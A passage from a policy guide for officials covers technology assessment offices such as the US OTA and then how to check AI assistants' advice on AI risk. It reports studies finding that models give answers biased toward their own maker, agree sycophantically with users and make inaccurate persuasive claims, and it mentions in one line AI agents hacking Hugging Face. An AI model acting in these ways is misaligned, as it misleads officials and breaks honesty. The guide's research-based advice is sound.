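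There is also a good case for waiting. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and built it around particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT came out the following year, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024. A government that legislates early may regulate the wrong thing, and a law is hard to withdraw once companies and regulators have adapted to it. Early rules can also protect large companies, which can afford the paperwork, from smaller competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting freedom on the basis of guesses also applies here.

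Rules that produce evidence avoid some of these objections, but companies have to pay for the assessments and may have to reveal secrets. The rules also reflect a view of what is worth looking for. For example, a register of large models will not reveal much about dangers from small ones. Reporting also cannot give direct evidence of a catastrophe that has not happened.

Waiting makes most sense when good evidence is likely to arrive before serious harm and the harm would be repairable. An official can check both conditions. Neither held for Covid-19 in March 2020, when infections were doubling within days and deaths were irreversible. For AI's effect on office jobs, the evidence improves every few months and a government could compensate people who lose out. Loss of control of AI, if it is possible at all, looks more like the pandemic. An adviser who recommends waiting should be able to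 say who is collecting the missing evidence and what finding would be enough to act on. If nobody is collecting it, the department has in effect decided not to act.

Acting early also requires honesty about how weak the evidence is. The 1989 offal ban protected people from an unproven danger, but ministers presented the ban as if it hardly mattered, and slaughterhouses treated it that way. An official drafting a similar rule for AI could write that the danger is uncertain but would be very serious if real, and that this is why the rule must be followed strictly.

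## Technology assessment offices

Government science advisers and testing institutes answer to ministers, so a parliament that relies on them gets its technical facts from the government it is meant to scrutinise. The US Congress was in this position in the 1960s, when much federal scientific advice came from bodies under the president. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. That year Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) reports that the OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

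### How the office made a report

The most detailed description of the procedure comes from a critic, Warner (1984). *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists 15 stages, which can be grouped into six steps.

1. A committee chair asked for a study, sometimes because the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members wanted one. The office's director and its board could also start studies, and staff often suggested topics to committees.
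2. The Technology Assessment Board decided whether to go ahead. Six senators and six representatives sat on it, with three from each party in each group. The director attended without a vote.
3. The office appointed an advisory panel of 12 to 20 outsiders, such as scientists, engineers and people from companies, trade unions and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticise the work.
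4. A small team of staff wrote the report, drawing on material from paid contractors.
5. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers commented on the draft. The team decided which comments to accept and wrote the director a memo listing the main criticisms and its replies.
6. The director sent the report and the memo to the board, which normally took about two weeks to approve publication.

The finished report was 200 or 300 pages long and cost about $500,000. It set out several options and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, explains in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the office made recommendations in its first assessment and then decided this was a mistake. Blair recalls that contractors wrote several of the early reports, but congressional staff found them too technical, so the office's own staff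 took over the writing. They also added one-page versions called "Senator-sized summaries".

Readers who could not check the science could still look at the list of panel members to see whether one side was missing. If a manufacturer and its fiercest critic had both attacked a draft, a gross error in either direction was less likely to survive, because each had reason to look for mistakes the other would overlook. A member of Congress who distrusted the office's politics could still use its account of the consequences and choose a different option.

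Panel members did not have to endorse the report, and the memo on criticisms went to the director and the board, so other readers could not easily tell which objections the team had rejected. Warner proposed letting panel members publish dissenting comments, which would have helped those readers. The board also scrutinized the work less closely than its membership suggests. Its meetings averaged less than an hour, and it usually approved proposals by acclamation because staff had already settled any differences with the members' aides.

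### The missile defence studies

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", a plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". The office expected committees to ask about the plan, so it commissioned a paper from Ashton Carter, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) examined whether lasers, particle beams and similar weapons could destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. A lay reader can follow one of the main difficulties, which is that the Soviet Union could respond to a defence by building missiles that burned out faster, leaving much less time to hit them. The American MX burned for about three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for about five, but studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile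 the size of the MX could finish burning in under a minute if it carried a quarter less weight. Carter concluded that the prospect of a successful defence was too remote to be a basis for public expectations or national policy.

Carter's paper avoided some of the usual steps. It was a background paper, which did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking. Two members of the Senate foreign relations committee, Republican Larry Pressler and Democrat Paul Tsongas, asked for it to be ready in time for a hearing. Board members received it on a Monday in April 1984, Pressler released it the next day, and on Wednesday the office's director, John Gibbons, read large parts of it aloud to the committee. Many people then cited it as the office's official verdict.

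The Pentagon asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". Gibbons asked three outsiders to review it along with the Pentagon's criticisms. They commended the paper, and he kept it in print. Warner describes all three as unsympathetic to missile defence but gives evidence for only one, the physicist Charles Townes. Another reviewer, the retired general Glenn Kent, had already helped with the paper, and Carter thanks him in it. Carter had also co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. Kent's help and Carter's role in the forum made the paper easier to dismiss, though neither shows that it was wrong.

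The board had ordered a full assessment a month before Carter's paper appeared, and the Office of Technology Assessment published it about 18 months later as *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). Its 21 panel members included Carter; Robert McNamara, a former defence secretary; managers from the weapons makers Lockheed and Martin Marietta; and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had signed a letter criticising Carter's paper. During the study, Warner estimated that opponents on the panel outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one.

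The 1985 report aimed to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the dispute. It traced the disagreement to differing views on Soviet intentions, whether existing nuclear forces were enough to deter an attack, what arms control had achieved, and how far the technology could go. It separated whether each device could work from whether a whole system could work against an enemy trying to defeat it, and treated whether such a system was desirable as a further question.

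The same distinctions would improve many briefings on AI safeguards. For example, a filter may resist every attempt to get around it and still not justify releasing a more dangerous model.

The report did not persuade the programme's supporters. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms accused the office of being obsessed with proving missile defence wrong. The same year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), an Associated Press headline called the office a "nonpartisan player". The United States never built the shield Reagan described, which is consistent with Carter's judgement, although the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to build it.

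### Neutrality as a survival strategy

The office had not always been careful about politics. Board members had their own aides working inside it. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board then stepped back from hiring staff and choosing panels, and Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made it a priority to stay out of party fights.

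The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, attributes this change to the office's position. Experts with a single boss, such as a president, have a reason to give answers the boss will like. The office had many bosses, from both parties and both chambers, and any of them might damage it if it sided with their opponents. Neutrality was therefore the safest course and did not require unusually virtuous staff.

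This account suggests judging a body that advises on AI by who could cut its budget. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to one department, so its staff have more reason to worry about disappointing one minister than the American office's staff had to worry about disappointing one senator. Its findings aren't necessarily biased, but a reassuring report deserves more trust if opposition politicians also had a say in the body that produced it.

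Neutrality also had a drawback. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites a 1991 study by two think tanks which found that both parties thought the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy. The article also reports Bimber's observation that the OTA had a less formal role in making policy than its sister agencies. Congress routinely needs the Congressional Budget Office to estimate what a bill will cost, but it could pass any bill without an OTA report, so most members would not have noticed if the reports had stopped.

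### Criticisms and closure

The most frequent complaint was that reports arrived too late. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, put the average at 18 months, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said reports often came out well after Congress had decided. To plan ahead, the office's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of future priorities in the late 1970s, but the committee chairs on the board objected because working on them would take staff they wanted for their own requests.

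Republicans also accused the office of bias. Democrats controlled the House the whole time the office operated, so House committee chairs, who could request studies, were Democrats. Even if its reports are accurate, an office can favour one party by mostly answering that party's questions. Richard Sclove, who campaigned for citizens' panels, argued that the office gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because choosing what to study and which effects to count involves values.

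Most members of Congress hardly used the office, because it worked mainly for committees. Blair says committee staff read the reports eagerly, while members' personal offices were much less likely to read them. This became a serious weakness after the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years and about a third of the membership changed. Many of the new members had never heard of the office.

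The new House leadership had promised to cut Congress's own spending. Graves and Schuman think it chose to close the Office of Technology Assessment by far mostly for the symbolic value of closing an agency. They also mention resentment of the office's work on missile defence and a perception that its staff leaned left. The office cost about $22 million a year, less than 1% of the legislative budget. Its critics said other agencies could do its work, but Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on its board, replied that 58% of its staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Attempts to move its work elsewhere in Congress failed. Even a Heritage Foundation witness who testified for abolition said that it did "good work and useful work".

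The Federation of American Scientists attributes the closure of the US Office of Technology Assessment to a lack of demand. Blair gives a similar account and doubts that the office's missile defence reports were decisive. A new office could therefore repeat everything its predecessor did well and still lose its funding the first time budgets are tight.

### Five offices compared

After closing the office, Congress gradually rebuilt some of its functions inside its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. European parliaments had meanwhile built their own offices. The Dutch Rathenau Institute began around 1986 under another name. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from around 1989 and Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) from around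 1990.

| Office | Size | Who asks the question | Speed | Example of work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (closed) | About 140 permanent staff | Committee chairs, the board or the director | 18 months on average | None on today's systems |
| GAO team | More than 100 staff | Mainly committees, or Congress through legislation | Quick two-page explainers, slower full assessments | Two pages on AI agents, September 2025 |
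| POST | About 20 staff, plus visiting doctoral students | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts approves topics | A few months for a four-page briefing | Briefing on AI's policy implications, January 2024 |
| TAB | About a dozen researchers | Committees and party groups propose, and the research committee decides | Often more than a year, but months for an urgent paper | Paper on ChatGPT, spring 2023 |
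| Rathenau Institute | Several dozen staff | Mostly its own board, sometimes ministries | Months to years | Scan of generative AI for the interior ministry, December 2023 |

POST's four-page briefings suit officials who have about an hour to read. Staff or doctoral students interview people on different sides of the issue, and outside experts review the draft. The briefings are too short for the detailed argument that OTA could present, but their length makes more people in Parliament likely to read them.

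Germany's office has shown that a parliament can get a useful study quickly. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* notes that the office's study of generative AI was among the first from any parliament, published six months after ChatGPT's launch. Like Carter's paper, it was a background paper, not a full assessment. An office that already has researchers and a route to the right committee can evidently skip some steps without causing a scandal, although chatbots in 2023 divided the German parties far less than missile defence divided the American ones.

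The Rathenau Institute mostly sets its own agenda, so it can study a question that no politician has raised. That freedom would have helped in early 2020, when British modellers were slow to study lockdowns. But a parliament has less reason to read a report it did not request.

GAO's team is the closest to OTA in size. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes GAO as having published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019, about six a year, compared with OTA's 15 to 20 a year. GAO also publishes two-page explainers called Spotlights. But it has no board of legislators from both parties to share responsibility for a controversial finding. Blair thinks it has not matched OTA's peer review or its access to outside advisers. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing". Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023)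 predicts that the team will grow if committees come to rely on it, which they did not do with OTA.

### The American proposals of 2026

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount. When OTA closed, it cost $45 million a year in today's money and had about 200 people, including contractors. At that cost per person, $6 million would pay for about 27 people. Zach Graves thinks a full equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

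On 29 October 2026 five members of the House introduced a bill to replace the old office with a Congressional Office of Technology. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) lists the Republican Jay Obernolte among them. Republican support matters because the last two House versions had only Democratic sponsors, and the number of co-sponsors fell from 51 to 31 to 11 over three Congresses. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO. Its staff might include scientists on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding. Congress had about two months to pass it before it would lapse at the start of the new Congress in January 2027.

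The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that this would mean losing 63% of its staff, stopping work that committees had requested and reducing investment in science and technology. Congress instead kept GAO's budget at about its previous level in the spending law it passed in November 2025.

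The federal National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has published two draft bills that would strengthen Congress's technical advice. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's technology team into law, guarantee its research independence and authorise $13.4 million a year. Any member of Congress could ask the team for help, which would address the old office's narrow support. The budget looks small, since it comes to about $134,000 a year for each of 100 staff and would have to cover everything from salaries to outside experts. Congress might also authorise the money without providing it.

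The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's other draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The leaders of the two chambers would appoint the adviser for five years from a shortlist of six staff from GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The idea goes back to a 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration. Either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution, which would give the adviser the same reason to be neutral that Bimber saw in OTA, but also a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The adviser would arrange monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. The draft does not require anyone to invite their critics, so legislators could easily hear only the companies' view of AI risk.

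### Technical fellows in legislators' offices

Fellowships are a cheaper way to give legislators technical help. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places emerging-technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, runs a fellowship that trains mid-career conservative staff in AI policy. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's AI policy director, told Transformer that staff often come to him saying that their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

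Fellows can answer questions faster than an assessment office. A fellow in the next room can explain the same morning why a benchmark score doesn't support a company's claim. Fellows can also say privately that a proposal makes no technical sense, which is harder for an office that must look neutral to both parties.

But a fellow's answer is one person's view. No opposing panel checks it, and often nobody outside the office sees it. Fellowships also depend on their funders. Some critics think too many have links to the technology industry, and other funders can bring their own bias. Horizon's early funding came largely from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also paid for the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Blair adds that scientists need a long time to learn how a legislature works, and he has seen fellowships succeed in some offices and fail in others. A fellow may leave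 just after becoming useful.

Legislators who refuse such help would still hear from companies. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying last year, the amount House Democrats had requested for a new assessment office. Meta spent $26 million. Kosar approves of privately funded fellowships but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire.

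Fellows could pass their members' questions to an assessment office and explain the answers, which would give the office the wider following that OTA lacked. An official in a government department can similarly put questions to a colleague on secondment from a university or company, as long as the colleague's interests are on record and someone else checks the important claims.

### Whether the reports changed decisions

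The evidence that OTA changed decisions comes mostly from people who worked there or sat on its board. Blair gives two examples. When Congress considered opening the electricity industry to competition in the 1980s, many companies warned that the system would fail. The office found that competition was technically feasible if Congress introduced it carefully, and Congress later went ahead. During the Clean Air Act debate, staff from both parties asked the office to calculate how particular provisions would affect particular states. Here the report may have mattered less than having its writers available to answer questions afterwards.

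These examples show that committees used the work, but not what Congress would have done without it. Critics could point out that Senator Jim Sasser said in 1979 that colleagues complained of studies gathering dust in a warehouse, and that Congress kept funding missile defence after three critical papers.

Too much else changed in 1995 for a simple before-and-after comparison to show what Congress lost when OTA closed. One sign of the effect is that Congress at first asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for more studies. Its requests soon fell back to their earlier level, according to an analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites. This could mean that Congress had little demand for such studies, or that the Academies were a poor substitute because they usually try to agree on a recommendation, while OTA offered a choice.

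### Keeping pace with AI

An 18-month assessment is too slow for claims about what the newest AI models can do. An assessment that Congress ordered in June 2025 would arrive about now. It would have been planned before AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, and before the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic. The panel might have held its last meeting before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

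Some questions about AI change more slowly. An assessment from 2025 could still be useful on how other industries report accidents, who should pay when an AI system causes harm, or how a regulator could inspect a company without leaking its secrets. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said in 2006 that many of OTA's reports were still useful, more than ten years after the office closed.

The two-week deadline in the 2026 bill would suit questions whose answers experts already know. It leaves no time to recruit a panel of opponents or consult 100 reviewers, so on a contested question the office would have to rely on its own staff or publish something as exposed to attack as Carter's paper. A standing panel on AI could partly solve this problem. Its members would come from AI companies, safety organisations and their critics, and the board would approve them once a year. For each urgent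 question, staff would draft a few pages, give the panel five days to object, and print any objection they had not accepted. This would cost far less than a full assessment and would show readers the kind of disagreement that the old memos to the director left out.

An assessment office could also examine evidence that outside readers of METR's report cannot see. The 1972 law allows the board to demand documents by subpoena, and OTA staff handled classified military information. Blair says that the office never used the subpoena power, because board members who chaired committees could press a reluctant agency themselves. A reopened office could ask an AI company for unredacted test results, have staff with no stake in a rival company study them, and leave trade secrets out of its published report. Its staff would still face the uncertainty that METR described, and the company might fight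 a subpoena in court. Legislators would at least have a second group of people, answerable to both parties, who had seen the evidence.

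## Asking an AI model to check the argument

An official who cannot wait for an assessment office can get an answer from an AI assistant within a minute. The Abu Dhabi government, for example, has given Microsoft's Copilot to 35,000 civil servants, according to Telecompaper's *Abu Dhabi government rolls out Copilot to 35,000 civil servants*. Many officials have taken courses on using such tools for everyday work. Using them to judge a claim about AI risk is harder, because the official often cannot tell whether the answer is right.

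Officials can easily check some kinds of help from an AI assistant. If it redoes a multiplication, they can confirm the result with a calculator. If it compares a quotation with the original report, they can search the report for the words. If it explains what a confidence interval is, they can check the explanation in a statistics textbook. If it finds sources, they have to open them to see whether they support the claim. It can also list an argument's premises, as the models did for the podcast guests, and the speaker can correct the list.

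An AI assistant can also argue against a claim, which is useful when no opponent is available before the minister's meeting. A hurried official will most want its verdict on the whole argument, but that verdict is the hardest part to check. The assistant cannot see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, so its answer about whether bottlenecks will slow the company down is a guess from public material, even if it sounds fluent.

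### One adviser or two opponents

People are bad at noticing that an AI adviser is unreliable unless someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, people who had been told the right answer after each conversation followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people trusted the always-wrong model at least as much as the always-right one.

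Nobody can yet tell an official whether an AI model has judged a claim about 2100 correctly. The official could at least ask the model ten questions about a field they know well, such as their own department's law, and count the mistakes, though a good score would not guarantee good answers about AI.

Hearing two models argue seems to help more than hearing one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts for experiments on unfamiliar scientific developments. Participants chose which of two statements was true. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. Others questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

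In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on claims about Covid-19 with 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream science on the subject.

| Study | Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate between two models | 41.3% | 57.6% |
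| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate between two models | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The debate readers in the first study started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so their 16-point rise overstates the benefit of debate. They finished about nine points above the people with one adviser. The single adviser was also a harsher test than an ordinary assistant, which has not been told to defend a false answer. These experiments show what happens when an adviser is wrong, but not how often advisers will be wrong. In the Covid study, about half of the people who had been right gave up the right answer when the adviser argued against it.

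Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. In the Covid study, people who saw a debate had a Brier score of 0.231 (lower is better), compared with 0.335 for people with one adviser. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

Carro and colleagues got their best results by having small groups read a debate and vote separately, then combining the votes with more weight given to confident voters. This raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not help. To apply this, three colleagues could vote separately on the same two arguments. Asking a second AI model to judge the debate is less dependable. GPT-5.2 judged more accurately after reading the debates, but the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

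Presentation can still mislead the readers of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and changed how one side argued, for example by adding jargon or making its arguments longer. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. People were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An official who asks for both sides should therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

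### The AI Security Institute's persuasion study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of how AI changes people's opinions. The team, which included Britain's AI Security Institute, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

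The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to offer plenty of information moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. Across all the versions tested, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

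The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. An AI checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of all claims accurate. But accuracy fell from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o when it was told to use information in its arguments. In the most persuasive combination, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors do not seem to be why the models were persuasive, since a model told to invent facts made more false claims without persuading more people.

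These error rates probably overstate those in everyday use, because an official's AI assistant has no instruction to persuade. The effect of quantity is more relevant. An answer with 20 facts seems well supported, but no official can check 20 facts before a meeting. It is safer to ask for the three strongest and check those. Debating experience offers little protection. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human persuaders AI outperformed included world champion debaters.

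### The maker's interest in the answer

Every widely used assistant comes from a company with a stake in what governments believe about AI. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the answers. In one test, a user quoted a post arguing that language models will not lead to AI as capable as people, and asked how likely it was that any company would build such AI from language models. Only the company tagged in the post varied. Two Claude models gave higher probabilities when the post tagged Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

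A model's choice of sources can also be biased. When a user asked for research relevant to a job offer, Claude Fable 5 cited one paper, which it often used to argue for moving, in 50% of answers if the offer came from Anthropic and 15% if the user would be leaving Anthropic. Opening every cited source would not reveal this, because each paper is real and the bias lies in which ones are missing. Many of the biases were small, and the results are not a fair ranking of companies because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models.

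Some evidence suggests that hiding names reduces bias. In another test, AI agents gave answers higher marks when a label attributed them to a more capable model, and sometimes when it attributed them to a model from the agents' own developer. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. An official could similarly replace "Anthropic" with "Company A" before pasting in a claim, although nobody has tested this on AI risk arguments.

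Hiding names cannot remove a general bias towards AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%. A model that overrates AI might exaggerate both its benefits and its dangers, so the bias could make risk arguments seem either weaker or stronger to it.

### Several models, similar mistakes

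Asking assistants from different companies is sensible if the worry is one company's interests, but their agreement adds little evidence because they tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

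When errors correlate at r, averaging n forecasts removes as much error as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For the three models, that is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasts. For three people whose errors correlate at 0.2, it is about 2.1. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as did models from the same developer. When the assistants disagree, an official at least knows which points to look into.

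### Agreement with the user

Assistants also tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites experiments in which models agreed more with a view the user expressed in the first person than with one the user attributed to someone else. Asking "Are you sure?" could make a model abandon a correct answer. Two officials who start with opposite views of METR's report could therefore each come away believing the assistant had confirmed their view.

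The danger is that an AI model's agreement feels like independent support. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), earlier experiments found that agreeable AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people trusted it more and thought it less biased.

Telling an AI model not to be sycophantic can backfire. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which tested six models, this instruction made Llama agree with users more and made two Claude models overcorrect, disagreeing more than they otherwise would have. Having the model reason through the opposite case before answering brought the bias close to zero in most tests. Officials can ask for this in one sentence, and should also leave their own opinion out of the question.

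### What quick help does to an official's own scrutiny

For many premises in an AI risk argument, "I don't know" is the right answer, and access to an AI model makes people much less willing to give it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

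Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and answer somewhat more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it. Newer models got most of the film questions right, so the experiments show how people treat wrong advice but provide little evidence of how often they would get it. Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), call this kind of deference "cognitive surrender". As Marcoccia and colleagues summarise the findings, people who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate but more confident.

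Judging an argument before seeing the AI's answer keeps the two opinions separate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. When applied to more than 41,000 past judgements on subjects such as skin cancer and fake news, the procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who had seen the AI's advice before deciding.

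The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and in those cases the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary AI advice. It also did worse when people on their own were barely better than a coin toss. It therefore suits questions officials can judge for themselves, such as whether a report supports a sentence in a briefing, much better than it suits the question of whether a future system will escape control.

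### Questions about one claim

Suppose a draft briefing states, "Independent testers found that AI has doubled the speed of AI research at Anthropic." Before opening the assistant, the official writes down how likely the sentence is to be accurate, and why. The official then asks the assistant these questions without revealing that view.

| Question for the assistant | How the official checks the answer |
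|---|---|
| What could "doubled the speed of AI research" mean? List each meaning. | Compare the list with METR's own description of what it measured |
| Which passage in the original report comes closest to this sentence? Quote it and give the link. | Open the report, search for the words and read the paragraphs around them |
| What are the three strongest facts for the sentence and the three strongest against it? | Ask again in a new conversation with the order reversed, then open the sources that matter most |
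| If models improve twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, how fast would they improve without AI? | Work it out by hand: the gain is 1, AI supplies 0.8 of it, and 1.2 times the old speed remains |
| Which parts of this can nobody outside the company check? | Compare the answer with METR's list of redactions |

If the assistant answers 0.4 to the fourth question, it has applied the 80% reduction to the whole speed instead of only to the increase. Readers can easily make the same mistake.

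The answers should show that the sentence presents METR's estimate of the speed-up and its separate guess about the cause as a single claim. The official could rewrite the sentence as "METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks a machine can grade, and guesses that AI's help explains most of the increase." A colleague who has seen METR's report but not the assistant's answers can then say whether the new sentence is fair.

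Debate experiments support asking for both sides, and the work on sycophancy supports keeping one's own view out of the question. The evidence for opening the source is thinner. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, so their results cannot show how much doing so would have helped. In the detective study, people who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but they had chosen what to concentrate on, so that focus may not explain the difference.
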